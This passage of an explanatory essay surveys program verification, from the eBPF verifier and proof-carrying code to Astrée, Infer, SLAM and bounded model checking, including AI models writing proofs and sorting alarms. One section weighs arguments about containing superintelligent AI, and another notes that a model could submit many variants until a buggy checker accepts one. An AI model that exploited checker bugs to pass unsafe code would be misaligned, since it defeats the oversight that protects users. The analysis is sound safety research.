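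*Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* (2024) describes Agni, a tool that translates the verifier's own C code for these calculations into logical formulas and checks them against conditions like this one. If Agni can't prove a calculation sound, it tries to build a small eBPF program that exposes the error. Its developers ran it on 16 versions of the kernel, starting with 4.14. These checks make the range tracking much more trustworthy, but a mistake in another part of the verifier, such as pruning, could still let a bad program through.

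### Languages in which every accepted function ends

The proof assistants Lean and Rocq take the restriction on loops further. By default, they accept a recursive function (one that calls itself) only with evidence that it always ends. This requirement prevents contradictions. If a system accepted the definition f(n) = f(n) + 1 as an ordinary function, subtracting f(n) from both sides would prove that 0 = 1, from which one could prove any statement.

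Both systems accept this function:

```
length(list):
    if list is empty: return 0
    return 1 + length(list without its first element)
```

Each call receives a shorter list, which the checker can see from the text of the function. Neither system accepts the next one as it stands:

```
steps(n):
    if n <= 2: return 0
    if n is even: return 1 + steps(n / 2)
    return 1 + steps(n + 1)
```

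When n is odd, the argument goes up, but the function always ends because the next call halves it. To get the function accepted, a programmer can supply a ranking function, here n for even numbers and n + 2 for odd ones, with a proof that its value falls at every call. Starting from 7, the arguments are 7, 8, 4 and 2, and the ranking function's values are 9, 8, 4 and 2.

Programmers who cannot find such a proof can add an argument that counts down by one at every call and make the function return "out of steps" at zero. The checker then accepts the function for the same reason that the eBPF verifier accepts a loop with a cap, but, like the loop, the function may stop before it finds an answer. Lean also lets programmers mark a function as "partial", which allows it to run without a termination proof but prevents proofs from relying on its definition.

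### Programs that arrive with their own proof

The ranking function for `steps` is a certificate, and a system can require certificates for other safety properties too. George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea in the 1990s as proof-carrying code. The consumer, such as an operating system, publishes its safety rules. For each program it receives, it derives a formula from the program's text that is true only if the program obeys the rules. The producer must supply a proof of that formula, and the consumer runs the program only if a small checker accepts the proof.

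The consumer does not have to trust the producer. If someone alters the program in transit, the consumer derives a new formula from the altered program and accepts the old proof only if it also proves that formula, in which case the altered program is safe too.

Sun (2025), in *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, proposed bringing this to Linux under the name BCF. When the verifier is about to reject a program, it writes down what would have to be true for the rejection to be justified. For the two stack traces, the formula is

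0 ≤ used ≤ 800 and used + (800 − used) > 800.

The kernel sends the formula to a solver running outside it, which tries to prove that no value of `used` satisfies the formula. The sum is always 800 here, so a proof exists. It takes 33 steps and 852 bytes, and most of the steps deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The kernel checks the proof and continues. Solvers of this kind have more than 500,000 lines of code, but the kernel only has to trust a checker of about 5,000 lines. Sun reports that 403 of 512 previously rejected programs passed with this method. The largest proofs, at about 8 megabytes, took up to three seconds to check.

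Even a small checker can have bugs. Cai and colleagues found 13 in BCF's checker, including proof steps that it accepted without checking, and showed that a forged proof could get an unsafe program past it. Their replacement, Keel, comes with a Lean proof that it accepts a certificate only if the formula has no solution, and that it finishes in time proportional to the size of its input. In their tests, Keel accepted every valid certificate that the old checker had accepted and ran 1.3 times as fast overall. The trusted base still includes the part of the verifier that writes the formula, the C compiler, and the description of the kernel functions that Keel calls.

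Proof-carrying code has always been laborious to produce, but AI models may change that. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, developed a correctness proof in Rocq for part of a compiler. The researchers gave high-level guidance and reviewed the result, but rarely had to help with the reasoning. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) and *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) apply Necula's idea to systems built on language models and to commitments made by AI agents.

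### Does undecidability make oversight impossible?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that no such scheme could control an AI far more capable than people. Their proof resembles the password example in the first section:

```
define HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on input I, cut off from the world
    harm_humans()
```

This program harms people exactly when T halts on I, so by the same argument no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input would harm people. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that containment is impossible too.

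The theorem is correct, but the conclusion depends on how the paper defines containment. It calls a machine containable if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and "allows it otherwise". The second condition requires a checker that allows every harmless program. The theorem doesn't rule out an auditor in the style of the eBPF verifier, which refuses `HaltHarm` unless somebody proves that T never halts on I, and so rejects some harmless programs.

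Alfonseca and colleagues reject formal verification because it works only for restricted programs and inputs. A superintelligence, they argue, would use a language that can express any computation and would take the state of the world as its input. Neither point is decisive. One can write an interpreter that runs any program inside a fixed block of memory, and prove that it never writes outside that block. Proofs also routinely cover every possible input, as the packet example does. And an auditor can check the code an AI produces without checking the AI. The eBPF verifier applies the same rules to a program whoever wrote it, so a cleverer author gains nothing unless the verifier has a bug or the rules omit something important.

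The objection still has some force when applied to the rules. "Never reads past the end of the packet" has an exact definition, unlike "never harms humans". If an AI acts in the world directly, instead of handing over a program with a narrow task, there may be no specification to check its behaviour against.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) replies to the impossibility argument by proposing that developers build AI systems only from parts and operations with proven properties. The paper assumes that a "judge" already exists, a program that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. If the judge returns false for the AI's output, the system returns a harmless dummy output instead. The AI must halt, because otherwise there is no output to judge. A single pass through an ordinary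 neural network always halts, but an agent that calls a model in a loop may not, so the paper proposes adding a counter that forces it to stop.

Guaranteed halting does not make other properties decidable in general, although Melo and colleagues also claim that it does. Program B in the first section always halts, but whether it ever returns 1 is still undecidable. The claim holds for their neural network because its input has a fixed length of L bits, so a checker could in principle try all 2^L inputs. They acknowledge that this would take far too long, that a system which halts may still be misaligned, and that the judge is the hardest part to write. Their filter is more practical than their decidability result because it only has to check one output at a time. If the AI writes eBPF programs, the verifier can serve as a judge for memory safety, and the dummy output is a refusal.

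### What refusal costs

These studies don't show what share of all correct eBPF programs the verifier rejects, because Sun's 512 programs and Zheng and colleagues' 235 cases were all rejections. They do show that rejections can be reduced. Adding proofs got 79% of Sun's programs accepted, though 109 were still rejected. *VEP* (2025) describes another way to reduce rejections, which shifts work to programmers by having them annotate their code so that a small checker can validate the resulting proof.

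*Rex* (2025) drops the separate verifier. Developers write kernel extensions in the safe subset of Rust, and a small runtime enforces termination as they run. More programs can load, but the runtime may have to stop one partway through. Cai and colleagues also object that this design requires the kernel to trust the Rust runtime.

A count of rejected programs leaves out some of the verifier's drawbacks, such as the packet bytes a program skips when its loop is capped. The verifier also checks programs only against its own rules. At least ten open-source eBPF programs passed it but still leaked data left over from earlier events to ordinary software.

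An AI author can do much of the rewriting. Zheng and colleagues gave three models 75 rejected programs to repair, and counted a repair only if the new version loaded and passed tests of its behaviour. Given the verifier's error log, GLM 5.2 repaired 28 at the first attempt, Qwen3.6 27B repaired 22, and a much smaller Qwen model repaired none. Given a clearer message that showed where the verifier's analysis had lost the fact needed to accept the program, the two larger models each repaired 38. The strongest models of 2026 were not among the three and would probably do better.

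A model can also easily submit thousands of variants of a program until the checker accepts one. This is useful when the checker is sound, but dangerous otherwise, because a variant may pass due to a bug in the checker rather than because it is a better program. Acceptance alone doesn't show which has happened.

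## Approximating every possible run: the static analysers Astrée and Infer

The eBPF verifier checks ordinary loops by simulating every pass, and stops after a million instructions. This limit is high enough for small kernel extensions, but an airliner's flight-control software can have over 100,000 lines inside a loop that runs for the whole flight. A static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it, can cover such a program only by analysing many paths, and all passes through a loop, together. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) provided the theory for doing this without missing any run.

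### Abstract interpretation and widening

An abstract interpreter tracks ranges or other coarse descriptions of values, as the eBPF verifier does, but where two paths meet, it continues with one range that covers both. Take a loop that counts to 1,000:

```
i = 0
while i < 1000:
    i = i + 1
```

Let X be a range for `i` at the head of the loop. The first time the program reaches the head, `i` is 0, and on each later visit it is one more than an earlier value below 1,000. Let F(X) be the smallest range that contains 0 and also i + 1 for every i in X with i < 1,000. If F(X) lies inside X, then X contains the first value and, whenever it contains one value, it also contains the next, so it covers every visit. Such a range is an invariant, and the analyser can find it without a hint from a programmer.

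The obvious method is to start with [0, 0] and apply F until the range stops changing, which gives [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on up to the fixed point [0, 1000]. The analyser needs a thousand rounds to get there. If the loop ran up to a number typed in by the user, with no limit on its size, the upper bound would rise forever.

Widening forces the search to finish. If a bound has moved outwards since the previous round, the analyser replaces it with infinity:

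1. Start with [0, 0].
2. F gives [0, 1]. The upper bound has risen, so widen the range to [0, ∞).
3. F now gives [0, 1000], because only values below 1,000 enter the loop body. This lies inside [0, ∞), so [0, ∞) covers every visit and the search can stop.
4. The range [0, 1000] covers every visit too, because applying F to a range that covers them all gives another that does. The analyser can keep this tighter range, a step known as narrowing.

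Each bound can jump to infinity only once, so the analyser finishes after a few rounds however many passes the program makes.

Narrowing repaired the damage here because the loop tests `i`. It doesn't help with a variable that the loop changes but never tests:

```
i = 0; hits = 0
while i < 1000:
    i = i + 1
    if input() == 1: hits = hits + 1
table[hits] = 1            # table has places 0 to 1000
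```

Each pass adds at most one to `hits`, so the last line is safe. But the analyser widens the range of `hits` to [0, ∞), and another round of analysis does not change it. The analyser therefore raises a false alarm that `hits` may lie outside the table.

A richer description that also tracks the difference `hits − i` removes it. The difference is 0 when the loop starts, and each pass raises `i` by one and `hits` by at most one, so `hits − i ≤ 0` stays true and widening keeps that bound. When the loop ends, `i` is 1,000, so `hits` is at most 1,000. Tracking pairs of variables takes more work. A program with 10,000 variables has about 50 million pairs, so an analyser for large programs has to choose which ones to track.

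### Astrée on Airbus flight-control code

Researchers at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris began work on Astrée in December 2001 with a 10,000-line sample of avionics code, according to Mauborgne's *ASTRÉE*. ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* reports that in November 2003 the tool automatically proved that the Airbus A340's primary flight-control software has no run-time errors, such as division by zero, access outside an array or arithmetic overflow. The program had 132,000 lines of C, and the analysis took 80 minutes and 300 megabytes of memory on a PC. From 2004, ENS extended Astrée to the A380's flight-control software, which Cousot (2007) puts at a million lines. These proofs don't show that the aircraft responds correctly to the pilot.

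All these programs have the same shape, which Feret (2013) describes roughly like this:

```
set up the state
loop forever:
    read the inputs
    compute the outputs and the new state
    write the outputs
    wait for the next clock tick
```

The code also leaves out much of what makes C hard to analyse. It never allocates memory while running, so the analyser knows every memory cell in advance. It has no recursion, so calls nest only to a limited depth and the analyser can examine a function separately for each place that calls it. It has no backward jumps outside ordinary loops. The code still has over 10,000 variables and a great deal of floating-point arithmetic.

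To count as a proof, the analysis has to end with no false alarms at all, or with a person ruling out each one. On a program of a few hundred thousand lines, a false-alarm rate of 5% would mean several years of work by hand. Ranges alone produce too many alarms on flight-control code, partly because it contains digital filters, which smooth a signal by mixing each new input with earlier results:

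```
x = 1.2 * x1 - 0.5 * x2 + input      # input is between -1 and 1
```

Here `x1` and `x2` are the previous two values of `x`. If both start at 0, `x` always stays between −5 and 5. But if an analyser records only that `x1` and `x2` lie between −M and M, it calculates that `x` may reach 1.2M + 0.5M + 1, which is larger than M for every M. No finite range is stable, so widening extends the range to infinity and the tool warns of an overflow. An analyser can avoid this by describing `x1` and `x2` together as a point inside a suitable ellipse. Each pass through the loop moves any point in that ellipse to another point in it, so the values stay bounded. Few ordinary programs would benefit from such a description, but it is useful for a whole family of control programs.

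Delmas and Souyris, engineers at Airbus, describe two rounds of specialisation. Astrée's developers first design it for a family of programs, and its users then tune it for each program. In their paper *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, Astrée first produces a small number of false alarms, which the engineers have to reduce to zero. This is feasible because Astrée has to give precise answers on only a few similar programs.

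Astrée's precision doesn't automatically carry over to other code. After four years of development, AstréeA, a version for avionics software in which several tasks interleave, could analyse the whole of its 1.6-million-line test program, "albeit with many alarms", according to ANR, the French research funding agency. According to *Astrée Sound Static code Analyzer*, a page by the reseller Indes, the commercial version of Astrée now also accepts recursion and dynamic memory. A sound tool can accept more programs and still raise too many false alarms on them to be useful.

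### Infer at Facebook

Infer also came out of academic research. Two of its inventors, Cristiano Calcagno and Dino Distefano, founded a company in 2009 to sell it, and Facebook bought the tool and its team in 2013, according to a case study for REF, the UK's assessment of university research. Facebook's code changes all day, uses dynamic memory everywhere and follows no single pattern, so Facebook could not use Astrée's approach of tuning the analysis until no alarm remained.

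Infer analyses one procedure at a time and saves a summary of what the procedure needs and what it may do. Consider:

```
find(name):
    if name is in the directory: return its record
    return null

show(name):
    r = find(name)
    print r.phone
```

The summary of `find` records that `find` returns either a record or null, meaning no value. When Infer reaches `show`, it uses this summary instead of reading `find` again, and warns that `r.phone` will crash if `r` is null. If `show` received `r` from its caller instead, Infer would add "r must not be null" to the summary of `show` and check that condition at each call to `show`.

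When a programmer edits `show`, Infer can reuse the saved summary of `find`. When a programmer edits `find`, Infer needs to reanalyse the functions that call it only if its summary changes. The amount of analysis therefore depends mostly on the size of the edit. A talk summary from @Scale, a series of engineering conferences, contrasts this with older tools, which either took hours and needed hand-written annotations or ran quickly and found only trivial mistakes. By 2019 Infer was checking code bases with tens of millions of lines, and developers had used its reports to fix more than 100,000 problems before the code reached users.

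Facebook gave up the guarantee that Astrée provides. Its engineers accepted some missed bugs to get fewer reports that nobody acts on.

Developers' response to the reports depended on their timing. In one case, developers fixed about 70% of the problems that an analyser reported during code review, but none of those it reported in a bulk list outside their normal work. *Continuous Reasoning*, a summary of a paper by Peter O'Hearn, who worked on Infer, explains that developers didn't want to return to code they had finished earlier, and that it was hard to tell who should fix which bug. Facebook put the fix rate during review at about 80% when it announced Infer's release as open source. These rates don't measure how many warnings were correct, because a developer may change harmless code to silence a false alarm or leave a real fault alone.

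### Static analysers on AI-written code

Researchers have used static analysers to compare AI-written code with human code, and the results depend heavily on the method. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) searched 8,933 pull requests (proposed code changes) from December 2024 to July 2025 for risky text patterns, such as passwords written into the code. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) ran the security analyser Semgrep on the files before and after each change in 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,918 C++ programs that three open-weight models and human programmers wrote for the same competition tasks. The study ran two static analysers, cppcheck and clang-tidy, and also executed the programs with extra checks for memory and arithmetic errors.

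| Study | Measure | AI code | Human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Pull requests with a risky pattern | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| Xia and Miller | Semgrep warnings per line, relative to human code | 1.14 | 1 |
| Xia and Miller | High-severity warnings per line, relative to human code | 1.51 | 1 |
| Mahmud and colleagues | Programs with a cppcheck warning | 34–46% | 45% |
| Mahmud and colleagues | Programs with a clang-tidy warning | 28–34% | 59% |
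| Mahmud and colleagues | Programs with an error detected when run | 9.3% | 2.6% |

The first two studies disagree partly because they count different things. Kraishan found almost no difference per line of code. The agents in that sample differed widely, from 1.6% of pull requests for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code, whose typical change was several times larger than the others'. Developers choose which tasks to give an agent, so a low rate may reflect easy tasks. Xia and Miller adjusted for project and file type, and their other data agree with their Semgrep results. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the lines written by agents and 2.7% of those written by humans.

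Mahmud and colleagues' results are the most awkward for static analysis. The static tools rated AI code as well as human code or better, but running the programs exposed errors in AI code more than three times as often. After adjustment for program length and test results, AI authorship still roughly doubled the odds of an error. A third method, model checking, reported faults slightly more often in the human programs, among the programs it could decide. The three models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B) are far weaker than the best models of 2026, so the error rates are weak evidence about current AI code, and the disagreement between tools is the more lasting result.

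Counts of warnings also depend on what the tools look for. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports CodeQL findings in 46.4% of 7,696 files attributed to AI, most of them to ChatGPT. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues ran three other analysers on 302,600 AI-written changes for *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) and found new problems in 9.1% of them. Of the 484,366 problems, 89.3% were maintainability issues, such as unused variables, and 4.7% were security issues. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 problems by hand and judged 85.9% to be real. About 23% of the problems they could track were still in the latest version of the code.

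Checking a sample of warnings shows how many are false, but not how many faults the tool missed. To measure both, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, had reviewers label 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, checking each for one specific weakness. The reviewers judged 61% of the programs secure. Semgrep classed 60% as secure, but the totals were close only because its missed vulnerabilities and false warnings nearly cancelled out. It missed 46% of the vulnerable programs, and 48% of its warnings were wrong. CodeQL missed 66%, and 33% of its warnings were wrong.

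*SecDrift* (2026) reports that a hand check found vulnerabilities in 24 of 90 AI-written programs, from six categories, that neither Semgrep nor another analyser, Bandit, had flagged. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, report a much worse figure, with six tools together missing 97.8% of the faults that a solver had proved possible. They founded the company Cobalt AI and may have a commercial interest in the result. Their test also covered only 50 security-critical prompts.

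Semgrep, CodeQL and Bandit mostly look for known dangerous patterns or data flows, and none of them is sound. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that a main cause of the tools' disagreements with experts is that the tools don't consider the application's context.

### Language models that sort alarms

Companies want to use language models to sort real alarms from false ones because this takes reviewers a lot of time. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied this at the Chinese company Tencent, where reviewers spent 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm. They tested four models on 433 alarms that reviewers had already classified, 328 as false and 105 as real.

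With a simple prompt, the models removed only 26–52% of the false alarms and also dismissed 16–38% of the real bugs. The best method first used static analysis to collect the conditions under which the program could reach the reported fault, then had a model judge whether those conditions could all hold at once. It removed 94–98% of the false alarms, and each alarm cost at most 12 cents and took about a minute to check. But it also dismissed 12–25% of the 105 real bugs, or roughly 13 to 26.

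The two kinds of mistake have different consequences. A false alarm that stays on the list wastes a few minutes, while a dismissed bug disappears from view. They also need different evidence. To confirm a bug, the model has to find one run that triggers it, but to dismiss an alarm it has to rule out every such run. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, give an example from an Android audio driver, simplified here:

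```
if value > 16: return error      # value is a 64-bit number
n = value                        # n is a 32-bit number
for i from 1 to n - 1:
    items[i] = ...               # items has 16 places
```

An attacker can defeat the check that `n` is at most 16 by supplying the negative number −(2³² − 17), which passes the check and becomes 17 when the program cuts it down to 32 bits. The loop then writes past the end of `items`. An earlier filter based on a language model had dismissed this warning, and human reviewers had missed the bug too.

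Li and colleagues' system, Evident, uses an abstract interpreter called Eva to decide whether a warning can be dismissed. Eva can't analyse a whole kernel precisely, so a language model writes a harness, a small program that sets up the driver's data and calls the relevant function. The model may connect objects and pointers but may not choose numbers. Every relevant numeric input must cover the full range of its type, which in the example includes negative values. Evident then checks that nothing in the harness has narrowed those inputs and that the analysis reaches the reported operation by the reported route. It dismisses a warning only if the harness passes these checks and Eva proves that the error can't occur in the harness.

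Li and colleagues tested the system on 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, 40 of them real bugs, and compared it with BugLens, an earlier filter, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With GPT-5.5 as the language model, the results were:

| Method | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| Codex | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 |
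| Evident | 102 | 0 |
| Evident, with the model choosing the input ranges and no checks | 116 | 9 |
| Evident, with the model deciding after Eva's analysis | 98 | 4 |

BugLens was right on 76.5% of the warnings and Evident on 71.0%, but BugLens dismissed 14 real bugs and Evident dismissed none, so accuracy alone would favour the wrong system. When GPT-5.5 saw Eva's result and made the final decision, it still overruled correct alarms in four cases, three of them because it misjudged how C handles integers. With three other models in place of GPT-5.5, Evident again dismissed no real bugs but removed fewer false alarms (78 to 98).

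Eva's proof applies to the harness, though, and nobody has proved that each harness preserves every dangerous run of the real driver. Zero mistakes on 40 bugs is compatible with a true error rate of about 7%, and 39 of the 40 bugs came from the same detector. The method takes about ten minutes of computing per warning and costs about 50 cents, so an auditor could afford to run it on thousands of warnings.

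Models also misjudge an analyser's reassurances. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, had models look for vulnerabilities in C and C++ functions, with notes from an analyser beside the code. Some notes were deliberately false, such as a claim that the code checks a length before using it. These false assurances lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms did far less harm. When a note reported that a check was missing from a repaired function, the model often looked for the check and found it. True notes raised accuracy by only about two points.

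Asking the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Liu and Gao did better by having the model compare each note with the code in a separate call, then showing it which notes had failed before it gave its verdict. This raised one model's accuracy when it was given false assurances by 12 points on 300 new pairs of functions. A second model's gain was half as large and could have been chance.

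## Searching every state up to a limit: model checkers for drivers and cloud code

Astrée covers every run of a program by merging paths, and the detail lost in merging can cause false alarms. Model checking keeps the program's states separate and searches all of them. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and independently Joseph Sifakis in France, founded the field in 1981. A state is the value of every variable together with the program's current position in the code. The checker starts from the possible initial states and repeatedly adds every state that one more step can lead to. If it reaches a bad state, it can print the run that led there. If it runs out of new states without reaching a bad one, no run of the program can go wrong.

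If the program has finitely many states, this search always finishes and needs no hints, but it may take far too long. One 32-bit variable has 2^32 possible values, about four billion. Three such variables have 2^96 combinations, about 8 × 10^28, and a program that reads three numbers from a user can reach them all. The variables fill only 12 bytes of memory, but a computer that checked a billion states per second would need about 2.5 trillion years to check every combination. This growth in the number of states is called state explosion. Model checkers for software avoid it by tracking only a few facts about the data or by limiting how long a run may be.

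### Abstraction refinement in SLAM

Microsoft built SLAM, whose engine Terminator later reused, to check whether device drivers follow the rules for calling Windows functions. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, a retrospective by its developers, uses the example of a spinlock, a lock that a driver takes before it touches shared data. The driver must acquire and release the lock in strict alternation. In simplified form, the driver's code is:

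```
if x > 0: acquire()
count = count + 1
if x > 0: release()
```

This code follows the rule, because `x` doesn't change and both tests give the same result. To prove it, SLAM first adds a variable `locked`, which starts as false. `acquire` sets it to true and `release` sets it to false. If `acquire` runs when `locked` is already true, or `release` runs when it is false, the program jumps to an error state. SLAM then has to show that the program never reaches that state:

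1. It writes a simplified program in which every variable is either true or false. At first the only variable is `locked`. The simplified program ignores `count`, and because it has no information about `x`, each `if` may go either way.
2. It searches the simplified program and finds an error path, which skips `acquire` and then calls `release` on an unlocked lock.
3. It tests whether the real program can follow this path. That would need a value of `x` that is not above 0 at the first test but is above 0 at the second. No such number exists, so the path is spurious.
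4. It adds a variable that records whether `x > 0`, since this is the fact that ruled out the path, and builds the simplified program again.
5. Both tests now depend on the same variable. The search finds no error path, so the real program has none either.

The final simplified program has two true-or-false variables, so the search checks at most four combinations of values at each line, compared with 2^64 if it tracked `x` and `count` as 32-bit numbers. The proof also holds for the real program because every run of the real program is also a run of the simplified one. If step 3 had found a suitable `x`, SLAM would have reported a real violation and the path to it.

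Each round removes the spurious path it found, but there may always be another one:

```
i = 0; n = 0
while input() == 1: i = i + 1; n = n + 1
while i != 0: i = i - 1; n = n - 1
if n != 0: error()
```

This program never calls `error`, because `i` and `n` rise and fall together. To rule out error paths that skip the loops, a tool might add the facts `i = 0` and `n = 0`. It would then need `i = 1` and `n = 1` for paths that go round each loop once, `i = 2` and `n = 2` for longer paths, and so on. The single fact `i = n` would rule out every error path, but the tool may never add it. No method of choosing facts works for every program, because it is undecidable whether a program can reach a given line.

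SLAM could therefore run out of time without an answer, but it seldom did on drivers. It reached a definite result 97% of the time on drivers for the older Windows Driver Model and 100% of the time on those for the newer Windows Driver Framework. Most of the rules concern the order of calls, so a proof needs only a few facts about the data. SLAM may have done better on the newer framework partly because Microsoft wrote the rules while the framework was still being designed, and the designers tried to change the framework when a rule was awkward to express.

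Static Driver Verifier, the product built around SLAM, also needed a model of Windows. A driver has no main program, so the tool supplied a harness to call the driver's routines, and stubs, simplified versions of the Windows functions the driver calls. A stub for a function that can fail returns either success or failure, and the checker explores both. People wrote these models by hand. If a stub leaves out a result that the real function can return, the checker may approve a driver that mishandles that result.

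People also had to write the rules. Most did not need a verification expert, although a senior manager had remarked early on that "It takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules." Verification experts wrote 60 of the more than 210 rules in the version released with Windows 7 in 2009. Software engineers and interns with no experience of formal verification wrote or revised the rest.

Microsoft has since retired the tool. According to Microsoft's *Static Driver Verifier Concepts*, the driver kit for Windows 24H2 no longer includes it, and CodeQL is to be the main static analysis tool for drivers. Microsoft's *SDV Deprecation Announcement* recommends CodeQL for its query language, which lets developers search code as they would a database. The certification test for drivers also uses CodeQL, as Eze (2025) explains in *Announcing Updated Static Analysis Requirement for Windows Driver Certification*. Since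 CodeQL is not sound, a driver can pass certification without proof that it follows the locking rule on every path.

### Bounded model checking

A bounded model checker keeps the data exact and limits the number of passes through each loop. CBMC does this for C and Kani for Rust. Take a loop that clears part of a table:

```
if n > 4: return
i = 0
while i < n:
    table[i] = 0          # table has places 0 to 3
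    i = i + 1
```

With a limit of two passes, the checker replaces the loop with two copies of its body. It gives each new value of `i` its own name and adds an assertion before each write:

```
if n > 4: return
i0 = 0
if i0 < n:
    assert i0 < 4
    i1 = i0 + 1
    if i1 < n:
        assert i1 < 4
        i2 = i1 + 1
        assert not (i2 < n)     # unwinding assertion
```

The checker turns this code into a formula that is true exactly when some assertion fails. A solver then looks for a value of `n` that makes the formula true, without having to visit the states one by one. CBMC can represent a 32-bit number as 32 true-or-false variables, so the formula reproduces the machine's arithmetic, including overflow.

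The first two assertions hold for every `n`. Without the last assertion, this would mean only that nothing goes wrong in the first two passes. If a programmer deleted the line `if n > 4: return`, the loop could write outside the table on its fifth pass, and a check limited to four passes would miss it.

The last line, the unwinding assertion, checks that the loop has finished. It fails for n = 3, which shows that two passes are too few. With a limit of four, every assertion holds, including the unwinding assertion, which now checks that no run needs a fifth pass. The result then covers every run of the program and also proves that the loop ends.

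If a loop runs for as long as a user keeps typing, no limit is high enough, and the unwinding assertion fails however many copies of the loop body the checker makes. A loop that counts to a million has a sufficient limit, but the formula grows with every copy and soon becomes too large to solve. Checking a program up to a fixed limit is decidable because the formula is finite, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether a sufficient limit exists.

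Solvers also have no guarantee of speed on finite formulas, and theorists long suspected that none was possible. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), introduced in 1999, stated that for some c > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, needs time 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that runs in time roughly 2^(n log log n / √(log n)), so the exponent grows more slowly than n, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). An internal Claude model found another such algorithm without human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both results come with Lean proofs, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) describes a later 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. The refutation changes nothing for solvers yet. Szeider calculated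 in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Recht's *Galactus the Devourer* (2026) classes it with "galactic algorithms", which are too slow to run in our universe. The refutation does remove a reason to think that a practical algorithm of this kind is impossible. It doesn't affect undecidability, because SAT was always decidable and the halting proof holds however fast the checker is.

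### Amazon and the Rust standard library

Amazon's cloud division has used CBMC on low-level C code such as boot loaders and encryption libraries. Its AWS C Common library also supplies test cases for the SV-COMP competition. In *Agentic Model Checking*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran several tools on 20 safe cases and seven buggy ones from this set. CBMC proved 18 of the safe cases and found all seven bugs, with no false alarms. CPAchecker, set up to use abstraction refinement, proved five, found four bugs and raised one false alarm.

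CPAchecker overtook CBMC on 29 Linux driver programs, finding 13 errors to CBMC's 10. Each program has an error that some run can reach. The programs have up to 1.7 megabytes of source code spread over many functions, and CBMC normally puts the whole program into one formula.

Amazon also supports work on the Rust standard library, which nearly every Rust program uses. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory, but programmers can bypass some of its checks in blocks marked `unsafe`, and the standard library has many of these. In November 2024 Amazon and the Rust Foundation invited outside contributors to help verify the library with Kani and other tools. For each function, somebody writes a harness along these lines:

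```
bytes = any 8 bytes
length = any number from 0 to 8
parse(bytes, length)
```

One successful check covers all 2^64 possible contents of the eight bytes, far more than any test suite could try. It does not cover nine-byte inputs, even if the unwinding assertions hold, because the harness never produces them. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (2026), an empirical study of bounded model checking in practice, summarizes the problem in its title.

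Language models can write many of these harnesses. *HarnessLLM* (2026) describes a system that starts from a library's existing tests, which show how to call its functions. From 494 tests in nine Rust libraries, it extracted 294 ways of calling a function, about 95% of them correctly, and wrote a harness for each in an average of 145 seconds. All 294 harnesses were syntactically correct, while Kani's own harness generator covered only 41% of the same set. The harnesses exposed six memory-safety bugs, five of which developers have fixed. However, a syntactically correct harness may still exclude inputs that matter, which can make a faulty function look safe.

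### Agents that write the assumptions

Some functions are safe only if their callers behave. Sun and colleagues give an example from VibeOS, an operating system of about 15,000 lines of C, written with substantial help from AI:

```
read_u32(p):
    return the four bytes starting at p, as one number
```

If `p` points to only three readable bytes, the function reads past the end of the buffer. CBMC will report this, but it is a bug only if some caller can pass such a pointer. According to Sun and colleagues, AI-written code often leaves such conditions unstated and doesn't check them in the function, and its callers happen to meet them.

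The BMC-Agent system has a language model write the missing conditions as a contract, which states what a function requires of its callers and what it guarantees. For `read_u32`, the model first proposes only that `p` is not null. CBMC returns a counterexample, a pointer to fewer than four bytes. No caller in the program can pass such a pointer, so the model strengthens the condition to "at least four readable bytes", and CBMC proves the function safe under it. When CBMC later checks a caller, it uses the contract in place of the function's code, which keeps each formula small. The CBMC engine that BMC-Agent uses had found 10 of the 29 Linux driver errors on its own. BMC-Agent found 18, including those 10.

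But a strong enough condition can remove any counterexample, including one that reveals a real bug. BMC-Agent therefore accepts a new condition on a function's inputs only if a solver finds no known caller that can violate it. Over 611 rounds of refinement, it rejected 95 proposed changes. Evident, which Li and colleagues built to sort static-analysis warnings, avoids the problem by never letting the model restrict numeric inputs. BMC-Agent's more permissive rule leaves a gap for public functions, because someone else may later write a program that calls `read_u32` with three bytes.

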